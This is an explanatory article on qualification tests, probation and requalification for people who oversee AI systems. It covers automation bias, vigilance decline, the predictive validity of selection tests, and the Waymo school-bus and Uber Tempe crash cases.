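# Qualification tests and supervised probation for people who oversee AI systems

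## What it means to qualify a person to oversee an AI system

Human oversight of an AI system is the work of monitoring what the system does and intervening when it errs. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress that an organisation has to set this up deliberately by assigning the job to particular people, training them and giving them the means to intervene. An overseer is anyone with such a job, such as the person behind the wheel of an automated test car, someone who confirms or rejects a face-recognition system's proposed matches, or an annotator paid to rate and compare a language model's answers. Employers often screen overseers before letting them work alone. A qualification test is any test a person must pass before getting live oversight work, and the practical question is how well the people who pass go on to oversee.

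On the morning of January 12, 2026, a driverless car run by Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. The car's software sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who help Waymo's cars from a distance, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. According to the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, the overseer who responded, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

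An overseer in that position has to notice what the system has got wrong or cannot resolve, judge what the situation calls for, and act in time. In this case the car had already taken the cautious option and stopped. The signals were also obvious, at least from the street. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes strobing red lights, two extended stop arms, clear weather and a dry road. The NTSB's investigation was still open at that point, so the reason for the answer was unknown.

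The same "No" could come from a lack of knowledge, skill or reliability. The agent may not have known what an extended stop arm requires traffic to do, which would be a gap in knowledge, the ability to state the rule. Or the agent may have known the rule but misread the scene, which would be a failure of skill, the ability to apply the rule when asked. Or the agent may have been able to read ninety-nine such scenes correctly but slipped on this one. That would be a failure of reliability, which means applying the rule unprompted, hour after hour, with nobody checking. An employer can test knowledge in minutes and skill in an afternoon, but can judge reliability only over long stretches of ordinary work.

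The agent's screen may also not have shown the signals clearly, a problem that no test of the person would detect. Gaube and colleagues put the availability of information first among their conditions for successful monitoring, ahead of the overseer's ability to detect and interpret it. They also warn that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting outputs quickly. A qualified person can therefore still fail because of a poor display or a quota.

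### Three forms of oversight

The job in Novi was to respond when a machine sent a request for help. Other overseers watch a machine continuously, and others review its finished outputs, and each of these three jobs needs its own kind of test.

In continuous watching, the overseer follows the system in real time and gets no warning before it fails. The operator of an automated test vehicle may sit through hours of faultless driving and then have a second or two to brake. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of intervention a handover and note that it depends on the overseer's awareness of the situation before she takes control. A fair test therefore has to be long and mostly uneventful, with a fault at a time the candidate cannot predict. The examiner should record whether the candidate reacted and how fast.

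Answering a request is a different task, because the system determines when the request comes and what the question is. The overseer hasn't seen what led up to the scene and often has few replies to choose from. A test can present a series of timed requests, and should include some with a poor view or a misleading question, where the right response is to keep the system waiting. Even a perfect score would cover only situations in which the system detects its own uncertainty, because it sends no request when it is confident but wrong.

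Reviewing finished outputs usually allows more time. For example, a radiologist may correct a report drafted by an AI tool, or an annotator may decide which of two answers is more accurate. The natural test is to give the candidate a batch of outputs, some of which the examiners already know are wrong. Examiners need to measure both the share of wrong outputs she accepts and the share of sound ones she rejects, because a candidate who rejected everything would catch every error but be useless as a reviewer.

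One job can involve more than one form of oversight. Land Line also reports that after a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, California, a remote assistant in Novi phoned the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Being good at answering yes-or-no questions is weak evidence that someone can handle an incident like this.

### From entry requirements to requalification

Gaube and colleagues count the question of who is qualified to oversee an AI system among those their field has yet to answer. The full screening sequence consists of entry requirements, a knowledge test, a simulated task, a period of probation and release, followed by requalification at intervals. Employers combine these stages in different ways and leave some out.

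Entry requirements sort people by background. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes overseers as typically either domain experts, who know the subject well enough to judge whether an output is accurate, or oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. A medical licence is good evidence that a doctor can read a scan, but the licensing body never tested whether she can tell when a machine has misread one. Gaube and colleagues argue that overseers increasingly need to understand how models behave and how they fail.

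The knowledge test requires the candidate to state what the system can and cannot do, when to stop it, and whom to call. It is cheap and weeds out people who have not learned the material, but it does not show whether a candidate who can define an active school-bus signal would recognise one at an angle in poor light. Any paper record of preparation has a related weakness. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of how law can enforce oversight duties, points out that outsiders can observe that somebody received training, but that this is a poor proxy for effective oversight.

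A simulated task imitates the live work, and errors in it cannot cause harm. The examiner knows the right answers, so she can score skill directly and give every candidate the same scenario. But the candidate knows she is being tested. She expects errors, probably more than in a normal week, and has to concentrate for an hour at most, so the score measures what she can do when she is most alert.

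On probation, the new overseer handles live work while a supervisor watches, corrects her and can remove her. This is the first stage that gives any evidence of her reliability, because errors now occur at their true rate and have real consequences. But serious errors may be too rare for her to encounter one. Suppose a system makes a serious error once in 1,000 cases and a probationer handles 500. The chance that she never encounters one is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61 per cent, and a spotless record would then be almost no evidence of how she would have coped. She also knows that she is being watched, and the supervisor may miss the same errors that she does.

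Planted test cases partly fix this. An employer hides items with known answers in live work and counts how many the overseer catches. This suits the review of finished outputs far better than continuous watching. A hospital can add an old scan to a reading list, but it would be irresponsible to make a car swerve on a public road to test the person overseeing it.

Release is the employer's decision to let the overseer work alone, based on earlier test scores rather than any new measurement. How far the decision is justified depends on the tests' predictive validity, meaning how closely scores match later performance at work. If predictive validity is low, there will be false passes, people who pass every stage but still do not oversee reliably. After release, the supervisor, who was the person most likely to notice false passes, is no longer watching, so they are harder to detect unless planted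 cases or audits continue.

Requalification repeats a test after release. The World Economic Forum's opinion article *The oversight paradox* gives the main argument for it, which is that people stay competent to oversee through practice, and the AI system now does the work that gave them that practice. The article proposes that overseers regularly work without the AI, much as pilots must fly without the autopilot, and demonstrate that they can override the system. It does not measure how fast overseers decline, so it cannot settle how often to retest them. Changes in the system are another reason to retest, since a person who learned the weaknesses of one version may know little about those of its replacement. An announced retest can detect lost knowledge and weakened skills but, like the original test, it will miss an overseer who has stopped looking carefully, because that person will look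 carefully on the day of the test.

### Why capable overseers miss errors

Psychologists have studied three ways in which people with adequate knowledge and skill fail to use them. Test designers can easily exclude all three by accident.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) observe in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that it is the only psychological bias the EU's AI Act names. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes two results: users overlook problems that the system failed to flag, and they act on incorrect advice. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists rated mammograms next to suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly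 fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones. The product was simulated and its suggestions were wrong unusually often, in 12 of 40 cases, so the figures do not carry over to any hospital. They do show that experience weakened the effect without removing it. The simulated AI gave ten correct suggestions in a row before its first mistake, which suggests a way to build a qualification test. A test that shows candidates only the raw cases, without a machine's answer, cannot detect automation bias.

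The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection as a person keeps watching for rare events. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* traces its study to the Second World War, when the British psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. In his laboratory the decline was robust after the first half hour, so an employer's twenty-minute simulated task would be too short to show it. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that a break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or abolish the decline, whereas urging people to pay special attention had no effect. The cause remains in dispute. Watchers may become worse at telling a target from its background, or more reluctant to report one, or they may stop attending to the display for a while. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026),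 in *Advances in vigilance research*, rank the decline among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology but still count its explanation as an open problem after more than 75 years.

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, hid mammograms with known cancers in the ordinary workload of a hospital's radiologists, who missed 30 per cent of the cancers. In a later test session, where half of the cases had cancer, members of the same group missed 12 per cent of the same cancers. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the hospital and the test session also differed in other ways. Laboratory experiments also support the effect, however. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites one in which the miss rate rose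 from 7 to 30 per cent as targets went from half of all trials to one in a hundred.

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing accept-or-reject decisions, helps explain how someone can score well on a test but perform poorly in live work. The theory separates sensitivity, written *d′*, which is how well an overseer can tell bad outputs from good ones, from the criterion, *c*, which is how much evidence she needs before she reports a problem. In the usual model, she catches a share Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*) of the bad outputs and wrongly rejects a share Φ(−*d′*/2 − *c*) of the good ones, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An overseer with a *d′* of 2 and a neutral criterion of 0 misses 16 per cent of bad outputs and rejects 16 per cent of good ones. If her criterion drifts up to 0.8 while her *d′* stays at 2, she rejects fewer than 4 per cent of good outputs but misses 42 per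 cent of bad ones.

Rarity appears to shift people's criterion for reporting a fault. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift towards reporting nothing when targets were rare, with no significant change in sensitivity. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The size of the shift is less certain than its direction, because smaller studies tended to report more extreme results, which can indicate publication bias. A test in which half of the items are faulty may therefore measure an overseer's sensitivity quite fairly but be a poor guide to the criterion they will adopt when only one item in a thousand is faulty.

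Mackworth found that feedback kept watchers alert, but in the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, telling people after every item whether they had been right was associated with a larger shift, probably because they learn from a long run of "correct, nothing there" how rare targets are. A supervisor who confirms each routine decision during probation might therefore train the new overseer to expect nothing wrong, although none of these studies tested supervisors.

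### Why airports and hospitals

Airport X-ray screeners and doctors who read scans belong in a comparison with people who oversee driverless cars and language models because they have long had to find important and very rare things among many ordinary ones. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts cancers at three or four for every 1,000 women screened in North America. Both groups also work with automated detection. For example, the mammograms that Evans and colleagues hid in the hospital's workload carried overlays from a computer-aided detection program.

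The main advantage of these fields is that researchers can find out who was right. A biopsy or a later scan can show whether cancer was present, and an airport knows which threat images it inserted itself. Researchers have therefore been able to compare test scores with performance on real work, which is far harder to do for an overseer whose mistakes may never be discovered. They also have some reason to think that selection could help, because *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* links stable differences between people to success in finding rare targets.

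The resemblance is limited because a radiologist who reads a scan with an AI tool does the task herself as well as overseeing the tool, and she can usually keep looking at the image until she is satisfied. Results about missing rare errors should apply fairly well to other people who review finished outputs, but they are weaker evidence about a test-vehicle operator who has a second to brake.

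## What a passed test can show, and how well tests predict work

Psychologists have compared people's test scores with their later work since the first decade of the twentieth century. Their research is about jobs in general, not overseeing AI systems, but it covers knowledge tests, simulated tasks and trial periods, so it gives a first idea of how much an employer can conclude from a pass.

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) calls predictive validity the most important property of any method of assessing staff. It was the standard summary of the evidence until 2022, when *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues) re-examined that evidence and concluded that the usual methods remain useful but predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought.

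To measure predictive validity, a researcher tests a group of applicants, waits until they have worked for a while, measures how well each does the job, and calculates the correlation between test scores and job performance. A correlation of 0 means the scores did not predict performance, and a correlation of 1 means they predicted it perfectly.

If test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, someone in the top half on the test has a chance of 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π of being in the top half at work, where *r* is the test's validity. That chance is 50 per cent at a validity of 0, 61 per cent at 0.33 and 68 per cent at 0.54. A test would need a validity of about 0.95 to raise the chance to 90 per cent, and neither review reports a method with a validity close to that.

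### Why an employer cannot simply check its own results

An employer that compares the test scores of the overseers it has released with the quality of their work is likely to underestimate how well the test predicts performance. It released only people who passed, so it will never learn how the others would have done, and the scores it can compare are all fairly high. When scores hardly differ, luck, motivation and other influences account for most of the differences in people's work. This weakens the correlation between scores and work quality, even though the test itself is no worse. Psychologists call this range restriction.

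The size of the effect depends on *u*, the standard deviation of scores among the people hired divided by that among all applicants. If the validity among all applicants is *r*, the validity among those hired is *ru*/√(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1)). Sackett and colleagues calculate that *u* is 0.60 when an employer hires the top-scoring half of its applicants and 0.41 when it hires only the top tenth. A test with a validity of 0.50 among all applicants would therefore have a validity of 0.33 among those hired if the employer took the top half, and 0.23 if it took the top tenth.

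An employer that kept the scores of the people it rejected can run this calculation backwards. It could also avoid the problem by testing everyone, hiring without regard to the scores, and comparing the scores with job performance later. In some of its studies, the United States Employment Service tested applicants and withheld the results from the employers who hired them. An employer of test-vehicle operators could hardly use this method, because it would have to put people who had failed the test in charge of a car.

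Most researchers take a shortcut and test staff who already do the job, which makes the study concurrent rather than predictive. The employer chose these people on some other basis, which usually narrows the spread of their scores on the new test only a little. If the old basis correlates at 0.50 with the new test and the employer took 30 per cent of its applicants, *u* is still 0.90. The drawback is that existing staff have already learned from the work and may take the test less seriously than an applicant whose job depends on it.

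Researchers also correct for poor measurement of the work. Most studies rely on supervisors' ratings, and when two supervisors rate the same person, their ratings correlate at only about 0.5 to 0.6. Random disagreement between supervisors makes any test look less predictive than it is, so researchers divide the observed correlation between test scores and ratings by the square root of the correlation between supervisors. For example, if supervisors' ratings correlate at 0.60, an observed correlation of 0.31 becomes 0.40.

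That correction removes only random error. A worse problem in the oversight of AI systems is that a supervisor who never learns which errors an overseer missed may rate a careless overseer as highly as a careful one. A test could then predict the ratings well but predict poorly how many errors people catch.

### Knowledge tests, work samples and job tryouts

The methods in the two reviews roughly match the stages an overseer may go through. A job-knowledge test covers the facts and rules of a particular job. In a work sample, the candidate performs part of the job under test conditions, so this method is the most similar to a simulated task. A job tryout is a trial period on the job, much like probation.

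| Stage for an overseer | Nearest method in the research | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Lower bound across settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry requirement | Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| Knowledge test | Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Simulated task | Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Probation | Job tryout | 0.44 | no estimate | no estimate |

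The last column allows for differences between workplaces by giving the value that validity exceeds in about nine settings out of ten, based on Sackett and colleagues' estimates. A job-knowledge test with an average validity of 0.40 might predict work much better than that in one company and much worse in another, and an employer can't tell from the average which to expect.

Earlier researchers corrected too much for range restriction in their figures for several methods, and psychologists usually give this as the reason for the lower figures of 2022. But it doesn't explain the fall for work samples and job-knowledge tests. According to the notes to Schmidt and Hunter's table, their data for these two methods allowed no such correction.

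The figure for work samples changed because Sackett and colleagues used different studies. They report that the 1998 figure came from a narrative review published in 1974. They replaced it with a 2005 meta-analysis of 54 studies and 10,469 people, which found an average observed correlation of 0.26, or 0.33 after correction for imperfect measurement of the work. All but one of the 54 studies tested people who already had the job, so the best available figure for simulated tasks is hardly a measure of how well they predict future performance.

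The 1998 figure for job knowledge came from a 1972 report on jobs in the petroleum industry. Sackett and colleagues instead used a broader meta-analysis from 1993. Its 59 studies of tests written for the job in question had an average observed correlation of 0.31. Across a larger set of 164 studies, which included tests of knowledge that had little to do with the job, the average was 0.22. If the same holds for overseers, a quiz about the system they oversee and its known faults should predict their work better than a general course test on artificial intelligence.

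Job tryouts have the least evidence behind them. Schmidt and Hunter put the validity of tryouts at 0.44 and thought range restriction unlikely, presumably because employers that use them hire people before judging them. Sackett and colleagues had too little information to include tryouts in their revised estimates. Many employers treat probation as the most realistic part of screening, and they may be right, but the closest estimate of its validity is still the older figure for tryouts.

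An employer can predict work better by combining methods. A later article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), examined every combination of up to five methods, including ability tests, structured interviews and integrity tests. The average validity of these combinations was 0.47 with the revised figures, compared with 0.51 with the old ones. Much of the drop in validity for single tests therefore disappears when an employer uses several that measure different things.

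### The dispute over the correction

The argument about range restriction matters most for tests of general mental ability, whose estimated validity fell from 0.51 to 0.31. The older figure started from an average observed correlation of 0.28 in studies of staff in medium-complexity jobs. Correcting for unreliable ratings raised it to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction raised it another 42 per cent to 0.51. The last correction required the spread of scores among applicants. The psychologist John Hunter did not have this, so he used the spread among staff pooled across many different jobs, which gave a *u* of 0.67.

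Sackett and colleagues consider this figure implausible. The spread of scores could shrink that much only if nearly every employer had been extremely selective and had hired using something almost identical to the test. A later set of 264 studies with the same procedure produced a *u* of 0.94, which would require almost no correction.

Sackett and colleagues also object to the common practice of taking *u* from the few studies that tested applicants, where restriction can be severe, and applying it to every study in the meta-analysis, although about 80 per cent of the studies tested existing staff. They prefer to make no correction when the real spread is unknown, because they think the resulting underestimate is small, while the overestimate from a wrong correction can be large.

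Job knowledge tests show most clearly how much the correction matters for a qualification test. The 1993 meta-analysis corrected its result up to 0.62 by assuming that employers hired the top-scoring half on the knowledge test itself. Sackett and colleagues rejected that assumption for lack of evidence and kept 0.40. Allowing for the most indirect restriction they considered plausible raised the figure to 0.44, or to 0.47 if supervisors' ratings were also less reliable than they had assumed.

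Oh, Le and Roth (2023) challenged this reasoning in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*. A related commentary, *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, points out that a lack of information about range restriction is not evidence that there was none. It cites average values of *u* of about 0.7 for tests of mental ability and about 0.9 for personality tests. It also cites older reviews in which studies of applicants and studies of staff gave similar results. It recommends estimating the spread among applicants from national norms, adjusted downwards.

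Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) reply in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* that they support correction whenever the necessary information exists. They accept that restriction is severe in some workplaces but consider such workplaces uncommon.

Newer work gives some support to sceptics of large corrections. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, attribute inflated figures for mental ability partly to the use of national norms instead of recent local applicant data. *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* (2025) compared the same assessment in existing and applicant groups at two large financial institutions, with samples of 2,942 and 2,880. Validity did not differ significantly between the groups, and the usual correction would probably have overstated it. But the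 participants were consumers rather than employees, so the result is only indirect evidence about hiring.

The dispute continues. Oh also co-wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025). Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, differs from both camps and calls any use of corrected validities for selection dubious.

An employer that releases only overseers who pass its own test directly restricts the range of scores among them, and the restriction may be severe. A weak correlation between scores and work among released staff therefore does not prove that the test is useless, but the employer cannot assume that the true correlation is high either. Even at 0.62, the most generous estimate for job knowledge, someone in the top half on the test would have only a 71 per cent chance of being in the top half at work.

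### How many weak candidates pass

An employer wants to know how many of the people it is about to release are false passes, but a correlation only describes the whole group. The number of false passes depends on the test, the pass mark and the candidates, as a small example shows.

Suppose 100 people apply to review an AI system's outputs. Forty are strong and catch 90 per cent of errors, and sixty are weak and catch 60 per cent, but the employer does not know which applicants are strong. The test contains 10 planted errors, and a candidate must catch at least 8 to pass.

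The chance that someone with catch rate *p* finds exactly *k* of the 10 errors is C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items out of 10. Adding the chances for 8, 9 and 10 gives 93 per cent for a strong candidate and 17 per cent for a weak one, so about 37 strong and 10 weak candidates pass. The test therefore cuts the share of weak candidates from 60 per cent of applicants to 21 per cent of those who pass, but these false passes will miss four errors in ten on average.

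| Test | Strong candidates who pass (of 40) | Weak candidates who pass (of 60) | False passes among those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 errors, pass mark 8 | 37 | 10 | 21% |
| 10 errors, pass mark 9 | 29 | 3 | 9% |
| 20 errors, pass mark 16 | 38 | 3 | 7% |
| 10 errors, pass mark 8, up to three attempts | 40 | 25 | 39% |

A higher pass mark removes most of the weak candidates but also turns away more than a quarter of the strong ones. Doubling the number of errors in the test while keeping the pass mark at 80 per cent removes more of the weak candidates and turns away fewer of the strong ones, because luck matters less in a longer test.

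Retakes weaken the test most, because nearly all the strong candidates pass at the first attempt and later attempts mainly give weak candidates another chance of about one in six. After three attempts, 42 per cent of the weak candidates have passed, and the share of passes that are false has almost doubled to 39 per cent. These figures assume that nobody improves between attempts. If the employer retrains people who fail, some of the later passes are genuine, but the employer would need a second test with new items and a higher pass mark to tell them apart from lucky ones.

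The share of false passes also depends on the mix of applicants. If only 20 of the 100 were strong, 42 per cent of passes on the original test with a single attempt would be false. A company that suddenly has to recruit many overseers from a weaker pool can therefore end up with a worse workforce even if its test stays the same.

Even these numbers are optimistic, because the example assumes that people catch the same share of errors at work as on the test, apart from chance. The correlation between test score and true catch rate is therefore 0.74, more than twice the revised figure of 0.33 for work samples. Suppose instead that scores and performance follow bell curves and correlate at 0.33, that 47 per cent of candidates pass, as in the example, and that "strong" means the best 40 per cent. About 49 per cent of those who pass would then fall outside the strong group, compared with 60 per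 cent of people chosen at random. Some of those who pass would fall only just outside the group, but the employer would still have gained fairly little from the test.

### How many planted errors a certificate needs

An employer may want to certify that an overseer catches at least 90 per cent of errors, rather than just rank candidates. Ten planted errors are far too few for that. Someone who catches exactly 90 per cent has a 35 per cent chance of finding all ten, so someone slightly below the required standard could easily get a perfect score too.

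The usual requirement is 95 per cent confidence, which means that a person below the standard should have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the standard is a catch rate of 90 per cent and the candidate may not miss anything, the employer needs the smallest number of test items, *n*, for which 0.9^*n* is at most 0.05. That number is 29, since 0.9^28 is 0.052 and 0.9^29 is 0.047. The same calculation gives 299 for a catch rate of 99 per cent and 2,995 for 99.9 per cent. As a rule of thumb, the employer needs about three divided by the miss rate it will tolerate.

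Many good overseers would fail such a test. Someone who catches 95 per cent of errors has only a 23 per cent chance of catching all 29. The employer can allow one miss, but it then needs 46 planted errors to certify a 90 per cent catch rate and 473 to certify 99 per cent. Retakes weaken the guarantee here too. With three attempts at the 29-error test, a person who catches exactly 90 per cent of errors has a 13 per cent chance of passing at least once, compared with 5 per cent for a single attempt.

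Collecting this many results is manageable for a reviewer who sees hundreds of outputs a day but much harder for an operator who faces one staged fault per shift on a test track. An employer that planted one error a week in live work would need just over six months to collect 29 results and nearly six years to collect 299. Airports, which insert hidden threat images into ordinary baggage screening, are among the few employers that could collect enough.

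All of this arithmetic assumes that the items are equally hard and independent, meaning that missing one does not make missing another more likely. Real test items are often not independent. If ten of the planted errors are wrong dates, a candidate will catch all ten or none, depending on whether they check dates. A lapse of attention can also make someone miss several errors in a row. Statisticians adjust for such clusters by dividing the number of items by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of items in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between items in the same cluster. Thirty errors in six clusters of five, with a correlation of 0.5, provide only about as much information as ten independent errors.

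Variety also matters because the certificate covers only the kinds of error that the examiners included in the test. A perfect score on 299 factual mistakes would not show whether the overseer notices a biased summary or a fabricated source.

### What people can do and what they usually do

A larger test reduces the effect of luck, but it cannot make candidates behave as they would on an ordinary day. In 1988 Paul Sackett, the first author of the 2022 review, studied supermarket cashiers with Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli. They distinguished maximum performance, the best that people can do when they try hard, from typical performance, the level at which they work day after day. Klehe and Anderson's *Working Hard and Working Smart* describes this as the difference between what people can do and what they will do.

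Klehe and Anderson tested the 1988 model with 138 participants who searched for information on the internet. Conditions designed to bring out maximum performance significantly raised motivation, which they defined as what people directed their effort at, how hard they tried and how long they kept trying. A qualification test is likely to have the same effect. If everyone tries hard during the test, the examiner sees differences in ability but not the differences in effort that will return afterward.

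Field evidence supports this. *Person—Situation Predictors of Maximum and Typical Performance* (2007) found that general mental ability was related to maximum but not to typical performance among 96 programmers and 181 cash-vault employees. A meta-analysis by Beus and Whitman (2012), *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance*, confirmed that ability is more strongly related to maximum than to typical performance. Ability is therefore probably related to typical performance too, but less strongly, even though the smaller 2007 study found no link.

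Beus and Whitman also found that the relationship between maximum and typical performance varied with the complexity of the task, the type of performance measure and the setting of the study. The time-related factors they examined made no meaningful difference, so lengthening a test may not get candidates to work as they normally would. A longer test may still be worthwhile because detection falls during a long watch, but candidates can still be on their best behaviour when they are tired.

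Asking people about their habits does not solve the problem either. Situational judgement tests present a scene from the job and several possible responses. Some ask what a person should do, which is close to a knowledge test, while others ask what the candidate would do, which sounds closer to typical performance. Sackett and colleagues put the validity of both versions at 0.26. Candidates may give the answer they think the employer wants.

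Planted test cases can measure an overseer's typical performance if she cannot tell them from the rest of her work. A formal test with similar items measures how well she performs when she knows she is being tested, so an employer could learn a lot by comparing the two results. If she caught 95 per cent of planted errors in the formal test but 70 per cent over the following months, she has probably kept her skill but stopped using it consistently, although easier items in the formal test could produce the same gap.

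The distinction matters most in jobs that consist of long periods of watching. The averages in the 2022 review offer little specific guidance on these jobs, because Sackett and colleagues excluded meta-analyses of single job families, but they give some indication of what kind of test to try. Personality questionnaires had low validities, 0.19 for conscientiousness and 0.09 for emotional stability, though these rose to 0.25 and 0.23 when the questions asked about behaviour at work. Sackett and colleagues conclude that employers do better, on average, to sample the behaviour a job requires than to measure general traits thought to lie behind it.

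For the operator of an automated test vehicle, that behaviour includes the hours in which nothing happens. Each sample would therefore take most of a shift and contain perhaps one fault or none, so the employer would need many shifts to judge any one person with much confidence.

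## Uber's test-vehicle operators and the Tempe crash of 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an automated test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added an experimental driving system to the car, a Volvo XC90. The operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed, had passed every stage of Uber's screening. A television show was streaming on her account throughout the trip.

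The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash almost second by second. Its *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* covers how Uber hired, trained and supervised its operators. With both documents, readers can compare unusually closely what Uber tested with what the job later required.

### What an operator had to pass

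Uber first checked applicants' driving records. Applicants aged 21 or 22 needed three years of driving experience, and older ones needed one. They could have at most three minor violations and no major ones (such as driving uninsured) in the previous three years, and no serious ones (such as drunk driving) in the previous seven. They also had an interview, a written test of driving knowledge and a criminal background check. Company policy required a drug test before employment, but Uber applied this policy inconsistently and never tested the operator in the Tempe crash.

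She was a plausible choice for the job. She had driven part-time for Uber's ride service and had spent several years moderating online content. Her record showed two speeding violations in the three years before Uber hired her in June 2017, which was within the number allowed.

Training lasted at least three weeks. The two NTSB documents divide the weeks slightly differently. In the main account, trainees spent the first week on company policies and getting used to the car. In the second week they drove on a closed course with obstacles including motorised dummy pedestrians, some of which used crosswalks while others jaywalked. Trainees also learned the limits of the driving system and practised the required posture, with hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake. They then had to pass a written test and a driving test.

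In the last stage, a short probation, an experienced operator rode with the trainee on public roads, coached her and decided whether to approve her or send her for more training. According to the NTSB, trainees also took a test after each block of instruction and had to pass a final exam. The operator in the crash trained from July 5 to July 28, 2017, and passed everything.

The closed course was well designed as a test of skill, and it included a pedestrian crossing the road where there was no crosswalk, as later happened in Tempe. But trainees on a test track are on their guard, and during probation an experienced colleague sat beside them, so both stages measured their maximum rather than typical performance. Before release, trainees never worked alone for hours with a camera recording where they looked and someone checking the recording afterwards.

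The tests seem to have measured knowledge and driving ability correctly. Investigators concluded that the operator's licence, driving experience and knowledge of the automated system were not factors in the crash.

### From release to the crash

By March 2018 the operator had driven 234 hours for Uber, 152 of them in autonomous mode. She had completed the same 11.2-mile loop through Tempe 73 times with the system in control. Uber had never reprimanded her and had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The award was based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which a manager can judge without knowing whether an operator watches the road.

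The 73 loops were weak evidence of attention, as a spotless probation is, and too few to show much about safety. After 73 loops without a crash, an employer can be 95 per cent confident only that the crash rate is below about 4 per cent per loop, or one crash in 25 loops.

The job had also changed since she qualified. When she trained, Uber put two people in each car. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, while the other used a laptop to follow the car's path and record unusual events. In September and October 2017, Uber introduced a tablet that made recording easier, and the company gave both tasks to the person in the driver's seat. She began working alone on October 25. Uber told investigators that the change let it run more test cars.

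The NTSB accepted that the tablet had simplified the recording task but found that the lone operator now had more to do and sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The second person had also kept watch and reminded the driver of her duties. Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, but nobody ever reported the operator in the Tempe crash. After October, there was usually no colleague in the car to notice if an operator watched her phone.

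Each car had a camera facing the operator, so Uber could still have sampled her ordinary work as often as it liked. Managers told investigators that they made random spot checks, but infrequently, and usually after a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. It retrained nine and dismissed nine, even though its disciplinary policy treated phone use at the wheel as a reason for dismissal. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at this operator's recordings before the crash.

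The 18 cases are a minimum count of violators. A violation rate can't be calculated from them because Uber kept a record of a check only when it found an infraction, and nobody knows how many recordings managers watched. Most of those recordings were of people already under suspicion, so the cases also don't show how common phone use was on an ordinary shift.

Even infrequent random checks would have provided that information. Suppose an operator watches her phone on every shift and a supervisor reviews the recording of one shift in 20, chosen at random. The chance of catching her within 40 shifts, or ten weeks on her four-day schedule, is 1 − 0.95^40, which is 87 per cent. If she uses the phone on only half her shifts, the chance is still 64 per cent. These figures assume that the supervisor recognises phone use on the recording, which may be harder if the phone is out of view, as it was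 in Tempe.

### The last 39 minutes

About 15 minutes before setting off, the operator took a phone from her backpack and put it at the bottom of the centre console, out of the camera's view. Streaming records show that a television show played on her account from 9:16 p.m. to 9:59 p.m., which included all 39 minutes on public roads. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no such activity.

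The car was moving for 31.5 of the 39 minutes, and the operator spent 34 per cent of that time, almost 11 minutes, looking down towards the console. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash happened one lap later. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

The driving system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and it discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Its design also did not account for jaywalkers, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them. The system did not detect that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact.

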